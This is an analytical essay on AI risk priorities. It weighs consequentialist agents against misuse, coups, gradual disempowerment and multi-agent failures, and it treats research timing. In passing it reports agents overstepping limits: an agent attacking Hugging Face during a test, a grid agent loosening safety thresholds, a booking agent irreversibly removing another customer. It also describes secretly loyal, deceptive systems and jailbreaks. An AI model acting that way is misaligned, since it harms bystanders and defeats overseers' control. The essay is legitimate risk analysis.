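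But the argument about speed depends on the task. Suppose a drug trial takes 300 weeks and a committee spends one week checking the AI's choice of drug. Removing the committee would save about 0.3% of the time, which doesn't seem worth the risk. Human review causes long delays when decisions take milliseconds or when an agent makes thousands of small ones, but it adds relatively little time when the action itself is slow. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may delay agents, but he expects the pressure to remain.

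He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a component fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It would need on the order of a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only about ten if it could choose each temperature to halve the remaining range. AlphaGo's networks reached professional strength by imitating human games but needed self-play to become superhuman. Branwen adds that an agent can always decline to act, so given enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should never do worse than a tool.

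Much of this is compatible with non-agentic AI. Most of the "actions" in his argument are choices about which examples to study, how long to compute or how to design a network, and none requires a preference about the outside world. Bengio and colleagues allow a learned component to choose searches and other tools, provided that success means a better approximation to the posterior, not some effect on the world.

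This answer works well for database lookups but less well for laboratory experiments, which change the world to produce information and nearly always produce more of it with more equipment. It also doesn't help with skills that take practice. A dataset of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a system that can't try things for itself may never learn to pick up a cup. Bengio and colleagues say that training the Predictor through its own interaction with the world, with feedback on the results, would bring back the pressure they want to remove, so some loss of ability is part of the design.

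Branwen also doubts that Google Maps is a tool. Google presumably tries out different versions on its users and keeps those that increase use, which favors versions that influence drivers even though nobody designed them to. A company selling a Predictor would be tempted to do the same. If it kept whichever version brought customers back, it would break the rule against rewarding effects, even if the training code stayed the same.

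### Whether people have to build them

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence doesn't require goals, but he also collected reasons why people might build goal-directed systems. People have goals and want help with them. A system that pursues a goal might outperform people, which is hard to do by copying them. Reinforcement learning was already making progress, and the intelligent beings we know of pursue goals. Knowing a system's goal might also make its behavior easier to predict in unfamiliar situations.

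Shah pointed out that the argument from human goals shows only that a person and an AI *together* should pursue a goal. The person could supply the long-term direction by giving the AI a new task every morning, and the AI could plan only for that day. This arrangement becomes harder to keep up if the AI is much more capable than the person, because the AI would then be better at making every decision she keeps for herself.

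The point about reinforcement learning has become stronger since 2019, because companies now train language models on long tasks with checkable results. The point about predictability looks weaker, because someone who knew that OpenAI's agents were pursuing a high score in a test would probably not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face. Shah's reasons are all about what people will want to build. None of them shows that a particular job needs a goal-directed system, so laws or better alternatives could still keep people from building such systems.

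### A predictor in a loop

Someone could make the Predictor, like any good oracle, part of an agent by putting it in a loop that repeatedly asks it about the available actions and carries out the best one. The Predictor would still be honest and have no preference about the result, but the whole system would be a consequentialist agent, possibly a very capable one.

Bengio and colleagues don't object to this in principle, but they want any agency to be in the scaffold, where people can read the goal and the rules, rather than in a network's weights. Bostrom had given similar advice about tools. He warned that a tool's internal search might find a plan that involved acquiring computing power and removing anyone likely to interrupt it. In that case, he thought, it would be better to design the system as an agent from the start, so that programmers could see the criteria that determine its output.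 But an explicit goal can still be a bad one, as it was for the grid agent that loosened safety thresholds to reduce outages.

The guardrail is supposed to catch such cases, but it only checks for harms that somebody has specified. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the first person on the list. The user immediately asked it to undo this, but it couldn't. A guardrail against blackouts or mass deaths would have let the agent go ahead, though one that checked for harm to other customers might have stopped it.

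Bengio and colleagues concede that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem. They say an imperfect definition is enough for their purposes because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and nothing trains the Predictor to exploit it. However, adding a planner introduces a search for plans that pass the guardrail. Suppose the planner considers 1,000 harmful plans and the guardrail misses 1% of them. About ten will get through, and if harmful plans achieve the goal best, the system will carry out one of those ten. A guardrail that is reliable on ordinary requests may therefore be much less reliable against a planner that considers many plans.

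A tool might also recommend the loop. *Tools want to become agents* describes a user who asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources she has. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most capable, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool can recommend this without desiring anything. The user can refuse, but she would be going against a tool that gives very good advice.

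Better tools could even make later agents more dangerous. *llms as a planning overhang* suggests that language models good at planning would speed up progress once agents arrive, because the agents could use planning ability that already exists. One response is to restrict agents and promote tools. The post expresses doubt that this would last and discusses the opposite, developing agents sooner, before the tools get too good. That seems reckless if agents are as dangerous as the argument assumes. The argument does suggest that whoever builds a superhuman Predictor should think hard before publishing its weights, since anybody could then add the loop that turns it into an agent.

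### What to ask of any such proposal

A decision-maker should first ask which specific tasks the system can do. The Predictor could plausibly forecast events, propose hypotheses and check an agent's plans. It could tell a manager how likely a client is to accept each possible meeting time, but a person or another program would still have to send the emails and handle any problems. If a program does that work, the safety argument for the Predictor no longer covers the whole system. A proposal that depends on such a scaffold for the valuable tasks needs a separate safety case for it.

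She should then ask how much worse the design performs than an agent with the same computing power on the same tasks. The comparison should include the time people spend reviewing answers and the share of answers that the guardrail withholds. Bengio and colleagues give no such figures because they have no trained Predictor to measure. The size of the gap matters because a hospital might accept a system that is 5% slower in exchange for a good safety argument, but few companies would accept one that is ten times slower unless the law required it.

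Replacing agents with non-agentic AI would require everyone capable of building a dangerous agent to hold back, including those who think they could build one safely, whereas using it to supervise agents does some good whenever one company adopts it. Suppose ten organisations could build a dangerous agent and each has a 90% chance of holding back in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 35% for one year and about 0.5% for five. A law or treaty binding all of them could make those odds much better, but the plan would then depend on the law at least as much as on the Predictor. The organisations would also have to stop their customers from putting the Predictor in a loop.

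## Weighing the case against, from catastrophes that need no such system

A catastrophe from AI doesn't require an AI with aims of its own. People could deliberately use a very capable system to cause one, and a society could lose control of its future even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument about consequentialist agents and still give the next grant to work on these other routes, because they seem more likely or because work on them achieves more.

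The dangerous systems Carlsmith describes combine advanced capability with agentic planning and strategic awareness. But only the capability has to be in the machine, because people can supply the planning and awareness. An intelligence agency could use an AI that is superb at hacking and persuasion but never looks beyond its current task. Officers would choose which governments to infiltrate, when to strike and when to stay hidden. Their victims would be no better off than if a machine had made those choices. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is a small example. The people behind it spent years preparing the attack, using a worm that had no strategy of its own.

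The officers and their AI together do form an agent with all of Carlsmith's properties, but it matters to a researcher where the planning happens. The officers have to talk to each other and move money, which investigators can notice. One officer can direct only so many systems at once, and she may be afraid of prison. The claim that this danger will come much sooner is a weaker part of the argument. It depends on AI becoming skilled long before it can plan, which was easier to believe when language models mainly answered questions. Companies now train them on long tasks, so skill and planning may well arrive together.

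Agents account for only some of the risks in surveys of AI risk. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, has three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include loss of control and plain unreliability, while systemic risks cover effects on jobs and people's autonomy. The blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) instead divides bad outcomes into misuse, loss of control and concentration of power, and notes that these can overlap. Neither scheme measures how likely each risk is, so an allocator can't simply split a budget equally among the headings.

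### People using AI as a weapon

Few people have ever been able to kill millions. According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, the world-ending technologies so far have been nuclear and biological weapons. Large technical, financial and logistical barriers, along with nonproliferation efforts, have kept both in the hands of a few nations. An AI that gives expert help lowers the technical barrier. If such systems become cheap, many more groups will get that help, including some that threats of retaliation would not deter.

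The AI involved in a catastrophe can be very simple. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites work from 2022 in which Collaborations Pharmaceuticals investigated whether machine learning for drug discovery could produce harmful compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. A model of this kind predicts the properties of molecules and does not make plans. But somebody still has to make and release the substance, and at that stage suppliers can refuse an order and the police can find a laboratory.

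The size of the risk therefore depends on how many would-be attackers fail today only because they lack knowledge. Suppose 1,000 groups want to cause mass death and each has one chance in 100,000 of succeeding in a given year. The total risk is about 1% a year. If AI makes every group ten times as likely to succeed, the risk rises to almost 10%. If it does so only for the 100 groups that already have a working laboratory, the risk rises to about 2%.

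### A small group seizing power

Even a dictator needs soldiers who will fight, officials who will collect taxes and workers who will turn up. *AI-enabled coups*, a post that summarises a longer report, describes how AI could end this dependence. AI systems become able to do these people's jobs, and a leader arranges for the systems to obey only him. After that, nobody can stop him by refusing an order or going on strike, and fewer human colleagues might expose him. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

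The loyalty can be open, as when a president insists that military robots put his commands first, or it can be secret. In the post's fictional example, the US government puts frontier AI development under one man in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer to him, and has each generation build a hidden loyalty to him into the next. Outsiders test the systems and find nothing, because his project is far ahead of theirs. The military deploys them, and eventually combat robots surround the White House. A real plotter might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

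No AI in this story has a goal that its maker didn't choose. But the secretly loyal systems pursue a hidden long-term goal and deceive their testers, so testing them would pose much the same problems as testing the deceptively aligned models Hubinger describes. This is why alignment audits and tight security around training help against both dangers.

According to *AI-enabled coups*, the risk of such coups is comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected, and the case for working on it is strong even if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A reader replied in the discussion that if a human takeover is that much less bad, preventing one may do harm. Suppose a human takeover destroys 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover destroys all of it. If there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover and a coup would rule it out, preventing the coup raises the expected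 loss from 10% to 20%.

This assumes that the coup and the AI takeover are independent, which another participant disputed. A plotter has to trust his AI systems to take power for him, and he can't have many people checking them because most people oppose him. If the systems give him power, they were probably obedient all along. If the chance of an AI takeover in those cases was 5%, the coup doubles the expected loss to 10%. Whether a coup reduces or increases the expected loss depends on what would have happened without it, and nobody knows that well enough to treat a human coup as insurance against an AI takeover. It seems wiser to favour work that makes both kinds of takeover less likely.

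### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that doesn't require anyone to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because these institutions need people to function. The second reason is easy to underestimate because no one has ever seen institutions that don't need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to paying for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies mostly make things that people want, using people's work.

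Once AI does the work better and more cheaply than people, a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses to one that doesn't, so other companies hand their decisions to AI too. People get less of their income from wages, and businesses care less about what ordinary people want to buy. The state taxes AI profits instead of wages, so, like a government that lives on oil revenue, it has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Its automated police don't refuse orders. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which may make it harder for them to organise.

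Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to repair another can just move the problem. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. The companies can also spend part of their growing profits on lobbying. People might end up rich but deciding nothing important, or at worst, AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

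The process could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions, so making each one do what its owner wants is not enough to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a shorter version, in which capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the effort to manage this risk would have to come late in that sequence, by controlling how society adopts AI and meeting people's economic needs. This work needs economists and political scientists at least as much as people who study AI agents.

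The weakest step in the argument is from losing wages to losing power. People could vote for redistribution, or destroy property, while they still have influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, model only feedback that makes matters worse and imagine a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. How people react to AI depends on what they believe about it, just as depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail. Fear of AI could produce strikes, bans or new political movements long before people become powerless.

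This is a good objection to treating the slide as inevitable. It is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest at some length and argue that an AI-equipped state could predict it and shut it down. Resistance may also come too late. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete, so people would feel the loss when their labour had already stopped giving them much leverage. Opposition isn't necessarily reassuring, either. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, and he thinks the most consequential disruptions may come from reactions to that expectation as well as from the technology.

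### Harm that builds up faster than repair

Kasirzadeh's *accumulative hypothesis* is that many smaller AI-related harms could weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the usual "decisive" picture, in which a superintelligence causes the catastrophe abruptly.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. People can't tell real recordings from forgeries, and they live under constant government surveillance. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people are too distrustful to cooperate on repairs. Countries that might have helped each other are busy with their own emergencies, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

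Whether damage from AI accumulates depends on how fast a society can repair it. Suppose AI does 8 units of damage a year to a country's institutions and the country can repair 10. The damage doesn't accumulate, even if each year's events are alarming. If AI does 12 units, 2 go unrepaired each year, and that shortfall grows if damaged institutions get worse at repairing themselves. Kasirzadeh accepts that societies can recover locally, but argues that their capacity to correct themselves falls as the damage mounts. Nobody has measured either rate for AI, and she calls for simulations and monitoring to find out how close a society is to the point where damage outpaces repair.

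She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which disrupted economies everywhere within months. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since supply chains and economies largely recovered.

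### Failures among many obedient systems

Another group of routes involves AI systems that each work as intended but go wrong together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three kinds of failure:

- *Miscoordination*: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, for instance because each expects the other to give way.
- *Conflict*: agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as two armies' advisory systems might when each recommends striking first.
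- *Collusion*: agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

Conflict is the clearest case for the objection. If two governments want incompatible things, an AI that serves one of them faithfully will work against the other. Aligning each system perfectly with its owner doesn't prevent a war and may make one easier to fight.

Errors can also spread. If 50 agents pass a piece of work along a chain and each has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 39%. If all 50 are copies of the same model, they may share a blind spot, in which case adding more copies as checkers won't help much. Testing each agent alone would miss most of these problems, and Hammond and colleagues complain that developers do test them alone.

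Many of these systems would be consequentialist agents, but none needs an aim that its owner didn't give it. There is no well-supported account, however, of how such failures would lead to a catastrophe. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs helped make US share prices plunge within minutes, and prices recovered most of the loss within the hour. The danger is greater in situations that nobody can pause and restart the way an exchange can pause trading, such as a military confrontation.

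### Whether to drop the line between misuse and misalignment

Most of these comparisons assume that one can distinguish a person misusing an AI from an AI acting on its own. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposed dropping that distinction. He argued that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself, and everything after the first instruction could look the same as misalignment.

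He thinks the technical work largely overlaps too. Monitoring users for dangerous requests takes much of the same equipment as monitoring models for dangerous actions. Detecting a *backdoor*, a trigger somebody planted to change a model's behaviour, is a similar problem to detecting a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave. Users *jailbreak* a model by finding an input that gets past its safety training, and one AI could do the same to another with a hidden message.

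Ngo considers the size of the actor more important for governance. Publishing powerful models looks reckless if the worry is terrorists with biological weapons. But the worst biological weapons have probably come from states, which will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so open models might do more for defence than for attack. A misaligned AI on a single server is also a different problem from one deployed throughout an army. He suggests thinking about *misaligned coalitions*, groups of people and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, without deciding who is in charge.

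The idea works well for detection and defence, where an attack needs stopping whoever started it, but less well for prevention. If an agent broke into a server because training had rewarded such behaviour, the developer should change the training. But if the head of the company ordered the break-in, training the agent to follow its developer's wishes more closely would make things worse. The idea also leaves out gradual disempowerment, which may not involve a coalition trying to grab anything. Ngo claims only that people usually don't need to know who is in charge, which seems right.

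### The view that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor question whether the focus on autonomous agents helps policy at all. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and treat inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them as separate steps. In safety-critical work, they argue, adoption can lag decades behind invention, which would give society time to adapt. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They would put defences against misuse downstream of the model, for example in the systems an attacker would target.

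In the essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend *resilience*, meaning many separate defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong. They warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A later piece, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, defends this recommendation against critics. It describes restricting the spread of AI as brittle because everything depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes the defences across society. Restriction also leaves powerful AI in fewer hands, which is another drawback if *AI-enabled coups* is right.

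*AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI isn't continuous with earlier technologies just because its effects are gradual at first. It allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be correct, though partly for the opposite reason: AI isn't normal, so letting defences fall behind is too dangerous.

Slow adoption also protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so no hospital or power company had to buy them before they could do harm. But better-protected servers would have helped regardless of the agents' goals, which supports investing in resilience. The disagreement matters most for measures that only make sense against an uncontrollable AI, such as concentrating all development in one guarded project.

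### What agents would add to the other routes

The first reply to this objection is that agents make several of these dangers worse. A terrorist with a good planning agent needs fewer skilled accomplices. A coup leader can't direct a million AI systems step by step, so his loyal AI workforce has to be made up of agents. Companies will hand over decisions much faster to systems that can run a project for months than to systems that only give advice. Limiting what agents can do would therefore reduce these dangers as well as the risk of an AI takeover.

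But this reply is about obedient agents, and much research on consequentialist agents tries to make them obedient. Such research does little to stop the terrorist and could help the coup leader. The reply therefore supports work on limiting and monitoring agents much better than it supports work on making them obedient.

Defenders of the priority also argue that only an agent resists correction, since a drug-discovery model won't resist being deleted. This is too strong, because people resist correction too. Terrorists hide, and coup leaders dismantle whatever could stop them. But we have long experience with human enemies, who are few and can't copy themselves. A misaligned agent may also already have access to the tools meant to catch it, if a company uses AI to write its security software and check its other AI systems.

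That access is also why measures against misuse may fail against agents. Identity checks keep dangerous customers from renting a model, but they don't apply to an agent inside the company. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help if the agent does harm while carrying out a harmless one, such as "get a high score on this test". The threat of prison deters some people but has no effect on software. An allocator therefore can't assume that a large budget for preventing misuse will also protect against agents.

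### Where the next unit of effort does most good

The size of a risk is only half of what an allocator needs to know. The other half is how much of it the next unit of effort would remove, where a unit might be a year's work by a good team. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose consequentialist agents account for 6 percentage points of the risk of catastrophe and misuse for 2. A unit of effort removes 1% of the agent risk or 4% of the misuse risk:

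$$\text{agents: } 6 \times 0.01 = 0.06 \qquad\qquad \text{misuse: } 2 \times 0.04 = 0.08$$

The next unit of work does more good on misuse, even though agents are three times as large a risk. Proving that agents are the biggest danger therefore doesn't settle where the effort should go. *AI-enabled coups* uses the same form of argument when it claims that coups are neglected, which is a reason to expect the next unit of work on them to achieve more.

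The answer changes as more of the budget goes to misuse. If each unit removes 4% of the remaining misuse risk, the eighth unit is worth just over 0.06 points and the ninth just under, so the ninth should go to agents. Moving the entire budget to misuse because of the first calculation would be a mistake.

The ranking also depends on differences so small that I doubt anyone in this field can measure them. If a unit removes 1.4% of the agent risk instead of 1%, it is worth 0.084 points and agents come first.

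Side effects can matter more than either figure. Monitoring that removes 1% of the agent risk and 2% of the misuse risk lowers total risk by 0.10 points, more than either specialised project. Suppose coups account for another 3 points. A method that removes 1% of the agent risk but raises the coup risk by 1%, because it makes AI more obedient to whoever owns it, lowers total risk by only 0.03 points. So it makes more sense to compare specific projects than categories of risk.

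### Counting each catastrophe once

The easiest mistake in these comparisons is to count one catastrophe under two headings. Suppose a terrorist group tells an agent to plan an attack, then calls it off, and the agent carries on. If this event accounts for 1 of the 6 points of risk assigned to agents and 1 of the 2 assigned to misuse, the total risk is 7 points, not 8. Kasirzadeh's scenario has the same problem because a cyberattack starts the collapse. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant asked whether a takeover counts as human or AI if the AI systems are almost certain to end up in control but keep a human leader for a while because he is useful.

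When comparing projects, it is fine to credit both the team that would have stopped the terrorists and the team that would have stopped the agent, because either could have prevented the attack. But adding the two credits together would count the same attack twice.

The other common mistake is to define "agent" so widely that every route to catastrophe involves one. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) describes all current AI systems as "optimization engines" that pursue the goals people give them, and gives trading algorithms and YouTube's recommendations as examples. It reasonably argues that an AI which obeys a badly chosen instruction can be more dangerous than one that rebels. But if optimising something is enough to make a system an agent, the drug-discovery model is one too. Giving priority to agents then means giving priority to nearly all of AI, which doesn't help anyone decide how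 to spend a limited budget. A critic can also bias the comparison the other way by counting only perfect utility maximisers as agents, so that no real catastrophe ever involves one.

One way to avoid both mistakes is to ask whether the AI would obey a sincere order to stop from the people in charge of it. The drug-discovery model would, so a poisoning counts as misuse. The robots around the White House would withdraw if their master told them to, so that case counts as a seizure of power. Under gradual disempowerment, any single system might stop at once, but its owner doesn't give the order because they would lose business to a competitor. If the AI would continue despite the order, the catastrophe counts as one caused by a consequentialist agent, no matter who gave the first instruction.

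## Setting research priority when arrival dates are uncertain

The value of research on consequentialist agents depends partly on when capable ones arrive. A ten-year project does little good if they arrive in three years, and a study of today's models may do just as little if the agents arrive in 2050 and work on different principles. Some people who want this research prioritized say the priority holds "regardless of timelines", which sounds like a way to avoid forecasting altogether.

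The phrase can mean at least three things. Let $v_A(t)$ be the good that the next unit of work on project $A$ would do if capable agents arrive in year $t$, and let $p(t)$ be the probability of that year:

- *Best in every timeline*: $v_A(t) \ge v_B(t)$ for every rival project $B$ and every year $t$. This needs no forecast, but $A$ has to win even in the year that suits it worst.
- *Best on average*: $\sum_t p(t)\,v_A(t) \ge \sum_t p(t)\,v_B(t)$ for every rival. This needs a forecast, and also an estimate of how much good each project would do in each year.
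- *Worth some effort in each timeline*: whatever the year, a sensible budget for that year would include some of $A$. The first unit of $A$ only has to be worth as much as the last unit of whatever else the budget would buy.

A project can be worth some effort without being the best one to fund in every timeline. Its priority also depends on how broadly project $A$ is defined. Research on consequentialist agents includes both theory about agents in general and experiments on the coding agents that companies sell now, so the subject could deserve priority at every date even if the best way to study it changes.

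### Starting before the systems exist

Nobody has built brain-like AGI, Byrnes's term for a future AI that uses the brain's main methods of learning and planning. Byrnes accepts that safety research will be easier once there is code to test, but he wants researchers to start now. One reason is that there may be several routes to AGI, and safety researchers can influence which one companies choose only before the companies commit to it.

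Some of the work can also be done before the system is built. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes points out that the source code of a brain-like AGI will have a place for a reward function. Nobody yet knows what to put there, so he treats designing the reward function as a priority, along with finding out how the brain produces human social instincts.

Byrnes also criticises people who talk as if nobody should prepare for a catastrophe until they are more than 99.9% sure it will happen. He is right, but this shows only that the research deserves some money, not how much.

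Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein made a more theoretical case in their technical agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), first published in 2014. They looked for neglected problems that researchers could make progress on immediately and couldn't safely leave to earlier AI systems. Most of these are about how an ideal agent should reason, and they overlap heavily with Demski and Garrabrant's four problems. Soares and Fallenstein compared the state of the field to computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly. Engineers then at least knew what they were trying to approximate, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion.

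Those 47 years are also the main argument against relying on theory. If capable agents arrive in 2035, a theory that is started now and takes as long to mature as computer chess did will be almost four decades late. In 2024 MIRI itself moved its main effort to policy and public communication because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

### How the date changes the value of a year's work

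In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a general reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

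Other effects favour starting early. Changing direction and improving skills both help more the sooner they happen. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has *serial depth*, meaning that each stage has to finish before the next can begin, so ten teams can't do in one year what one team does in ten. The case for slow theoretical research depends most on this last argument, which is the one Ord was least certain about.

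Ord concluded that the next decade should go mostly to recruitment and setting directions, with more research on specific risks in the decades after that. That decade ended in 2024. He also assumed that most of the AI risk was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. By his own reasoning, the case for direct research is much stronger now than when he wrote.

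Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, puts numbers on the choice between preparing for an early arrival, within 20 years, and a later one, 20 to 70 years away. He assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. In that case, he argues, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so an extra year's work is worth less the more work others will do before the deadline. An early arrival leaves less time for others to contribute, which makes each unit of work on it count for more:

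$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

$S$ stands for AI that arrives soon and $L$ for AI that arrives later. For each scenario, $p$ is its probability, $n$ is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, $r$ is the total work people will do before the deadline, and $v$ is the value of an extra unit of work. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22 for $p_S/p_L$, 1.5 for $n_S/n_L$ and 10 for $r_L/r_S$, which multiply to give 3.3 for $v_S/v_L$. By these estimates, an extra unit of work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as one on the later scenario, even though the researchers thought the early scenario less than a quarter as likely.

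The individual estimates varied so much that the lowest figures for each ratio multiply to 0.12 and the highest to 153. Cotton-Barratt's other model also reverses the ranking. It assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase decades later. Only the probabilities and the amount of past work then matter, and the same colleagues' medians give $0.22 \times 3 = 0.66$, which makes work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable. He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models and favours a portfolio.

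His probabilities are now out of date. Someone who now thinks the two scenarios are equally likely would replace 0.22 with 1. If the other estimates still held, both models would then favour the early scenario, by factors of 15 and 3.

Funders face a similar problem, because they can invest money and spend it later. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that they should probably be spending more now. It reports that funding in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, grew by roughly 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. Such growth could be a reason to save, but people who plan to spend later also have to allow for losses. The FTX Foundation, one of the funders the paper names, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

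### Starting with the systems people already have

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, made the best-known case for starting with present methods in his 2016 essay *Prosaic AI Alignment*. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI built by scaling up known techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He argued that AGI might be built this way, and that if so, it could come soon, leaving researchers less time to prepare than if it still depended on unknown discoveries.

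Researchers would also have a fairly good idea of what they were preparing for, and could run experiments on smaller versions. This largely avoids Ord's nearsightedness problem. Finding that nobody could align such a system would be useful too, because it would give developers a strong reason to slow down together. Ten years later, the leading systems are still neural networks that companies improve largely by scaling, so Christiano's bet looks good so far.

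Another argument for leaving theory until later is that AI may be able to do it. If companies soon have systems that can do good research under human control, those systems might do in months what would take people decades, which would make theoretical work that people do now less valuable. But the systems' results are only useful if people can check them, and Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because they thought people would need the answers before trusting a very capable system. A sensible compromise is for theorists to concentrate on stating problems precisely enough that a proof or an experiment would settle them, since AI systems could then do much of the rest.

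### How much current models reveal about later ones

Experiments on current AI systems help with later ones only if the findings carry over, and alignment researchers disagree sharply about whether they will. Some argue that current AI provides almost no data relevant to aligning AGI. In their view, humans are the only generally intelligent systems available to study, and humans deceive each other, plan ahead and override habits learned in a particular setting. They argue that language models aren't generally intelligent in this sense, so a reassuring result about them may not hold for a system that is.

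Their critics answer that comparisons with humans can support almost any conclusion. Most people don't try to destroy the world, and most care about others, so the comparison could just as well be reassuring. The critics want to see a shared mechanism. An electronic circuit can simulate a spring because similar equations govern both, but nobody has identified a comparable link between human ambition and future software.

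One critic nevertheless put the chance of a huge catastrophe at 5–15%. He expected dangerous agency to come from the software people build around models, and doubted that a network would keep a plan out of its written reasoning. Researchers who share his view should study how people connect models to tools, while those who fear hidden plans should study the network's internals.

It works better to look for a shared mechanism behind each individual finding than behind "current AI" as a whole. Reward hacking should carry over to almost any agent that developers train on a proxy reward, because it results from the gap between the proxy and what they want. Amodei's observation that models have a mixture of humanlike motivations probably doesn't carry over to an agent that learns from scratch, since he attributes those motivations to pretraining on human text.

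Byrnes thinks language models and RL agents are such different algorithms that nobody can extrapolate from one to the other. For example, he says a brain-like AGI would keep learning while it ran, so researchers would have to keep re-analyzing its internal activity, and its world model might have millions of entries. A company that paused its system for each inspection could lose to one that didn't. These problems affect slow manual methods most, so a quick automatic check might still be useful.

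Researchers can also run small experiments now on systems other than language models, such as MuZero and DreamerV3, which are much closer to the kind of AI that worries Byrnes. If a method for making an agent accept shutdown fails in Minecraft, it is unlikely to work on a more capable agent of the same design. Minecraft is an easy test, though, so a method that succeeds there may still fail on the more capable agent.

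### If AGI needs a new paradigm

Many sceptics think that language models will never become AGI and conclude that AGI must be far away. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), grants the premise for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for $T$ years will probably last about as long again. A common version gives the chance that the next breakthrough comes within $t$ years as

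$$P(\text{within } t \text{ years}) = \frac{t}{t+T}$$

and this reproduces his figures. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, dates from 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote. An equally big advance therefore has an even chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance of arriving within three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives an even chance of a comparable advance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five.

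The result depends heavily on which past breakthrough one picks. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the neural networks of the 1950s and the step-by-step reasoning that language models gained in 2024. Starting from those puts the 25% mark anywhere from eight months to more than twenty years away. To use the law, one therefore has to know how big an advance AGI needs, which is what the sceptics and their opponents disagree about. An advance as big as the transformer might not be enough.

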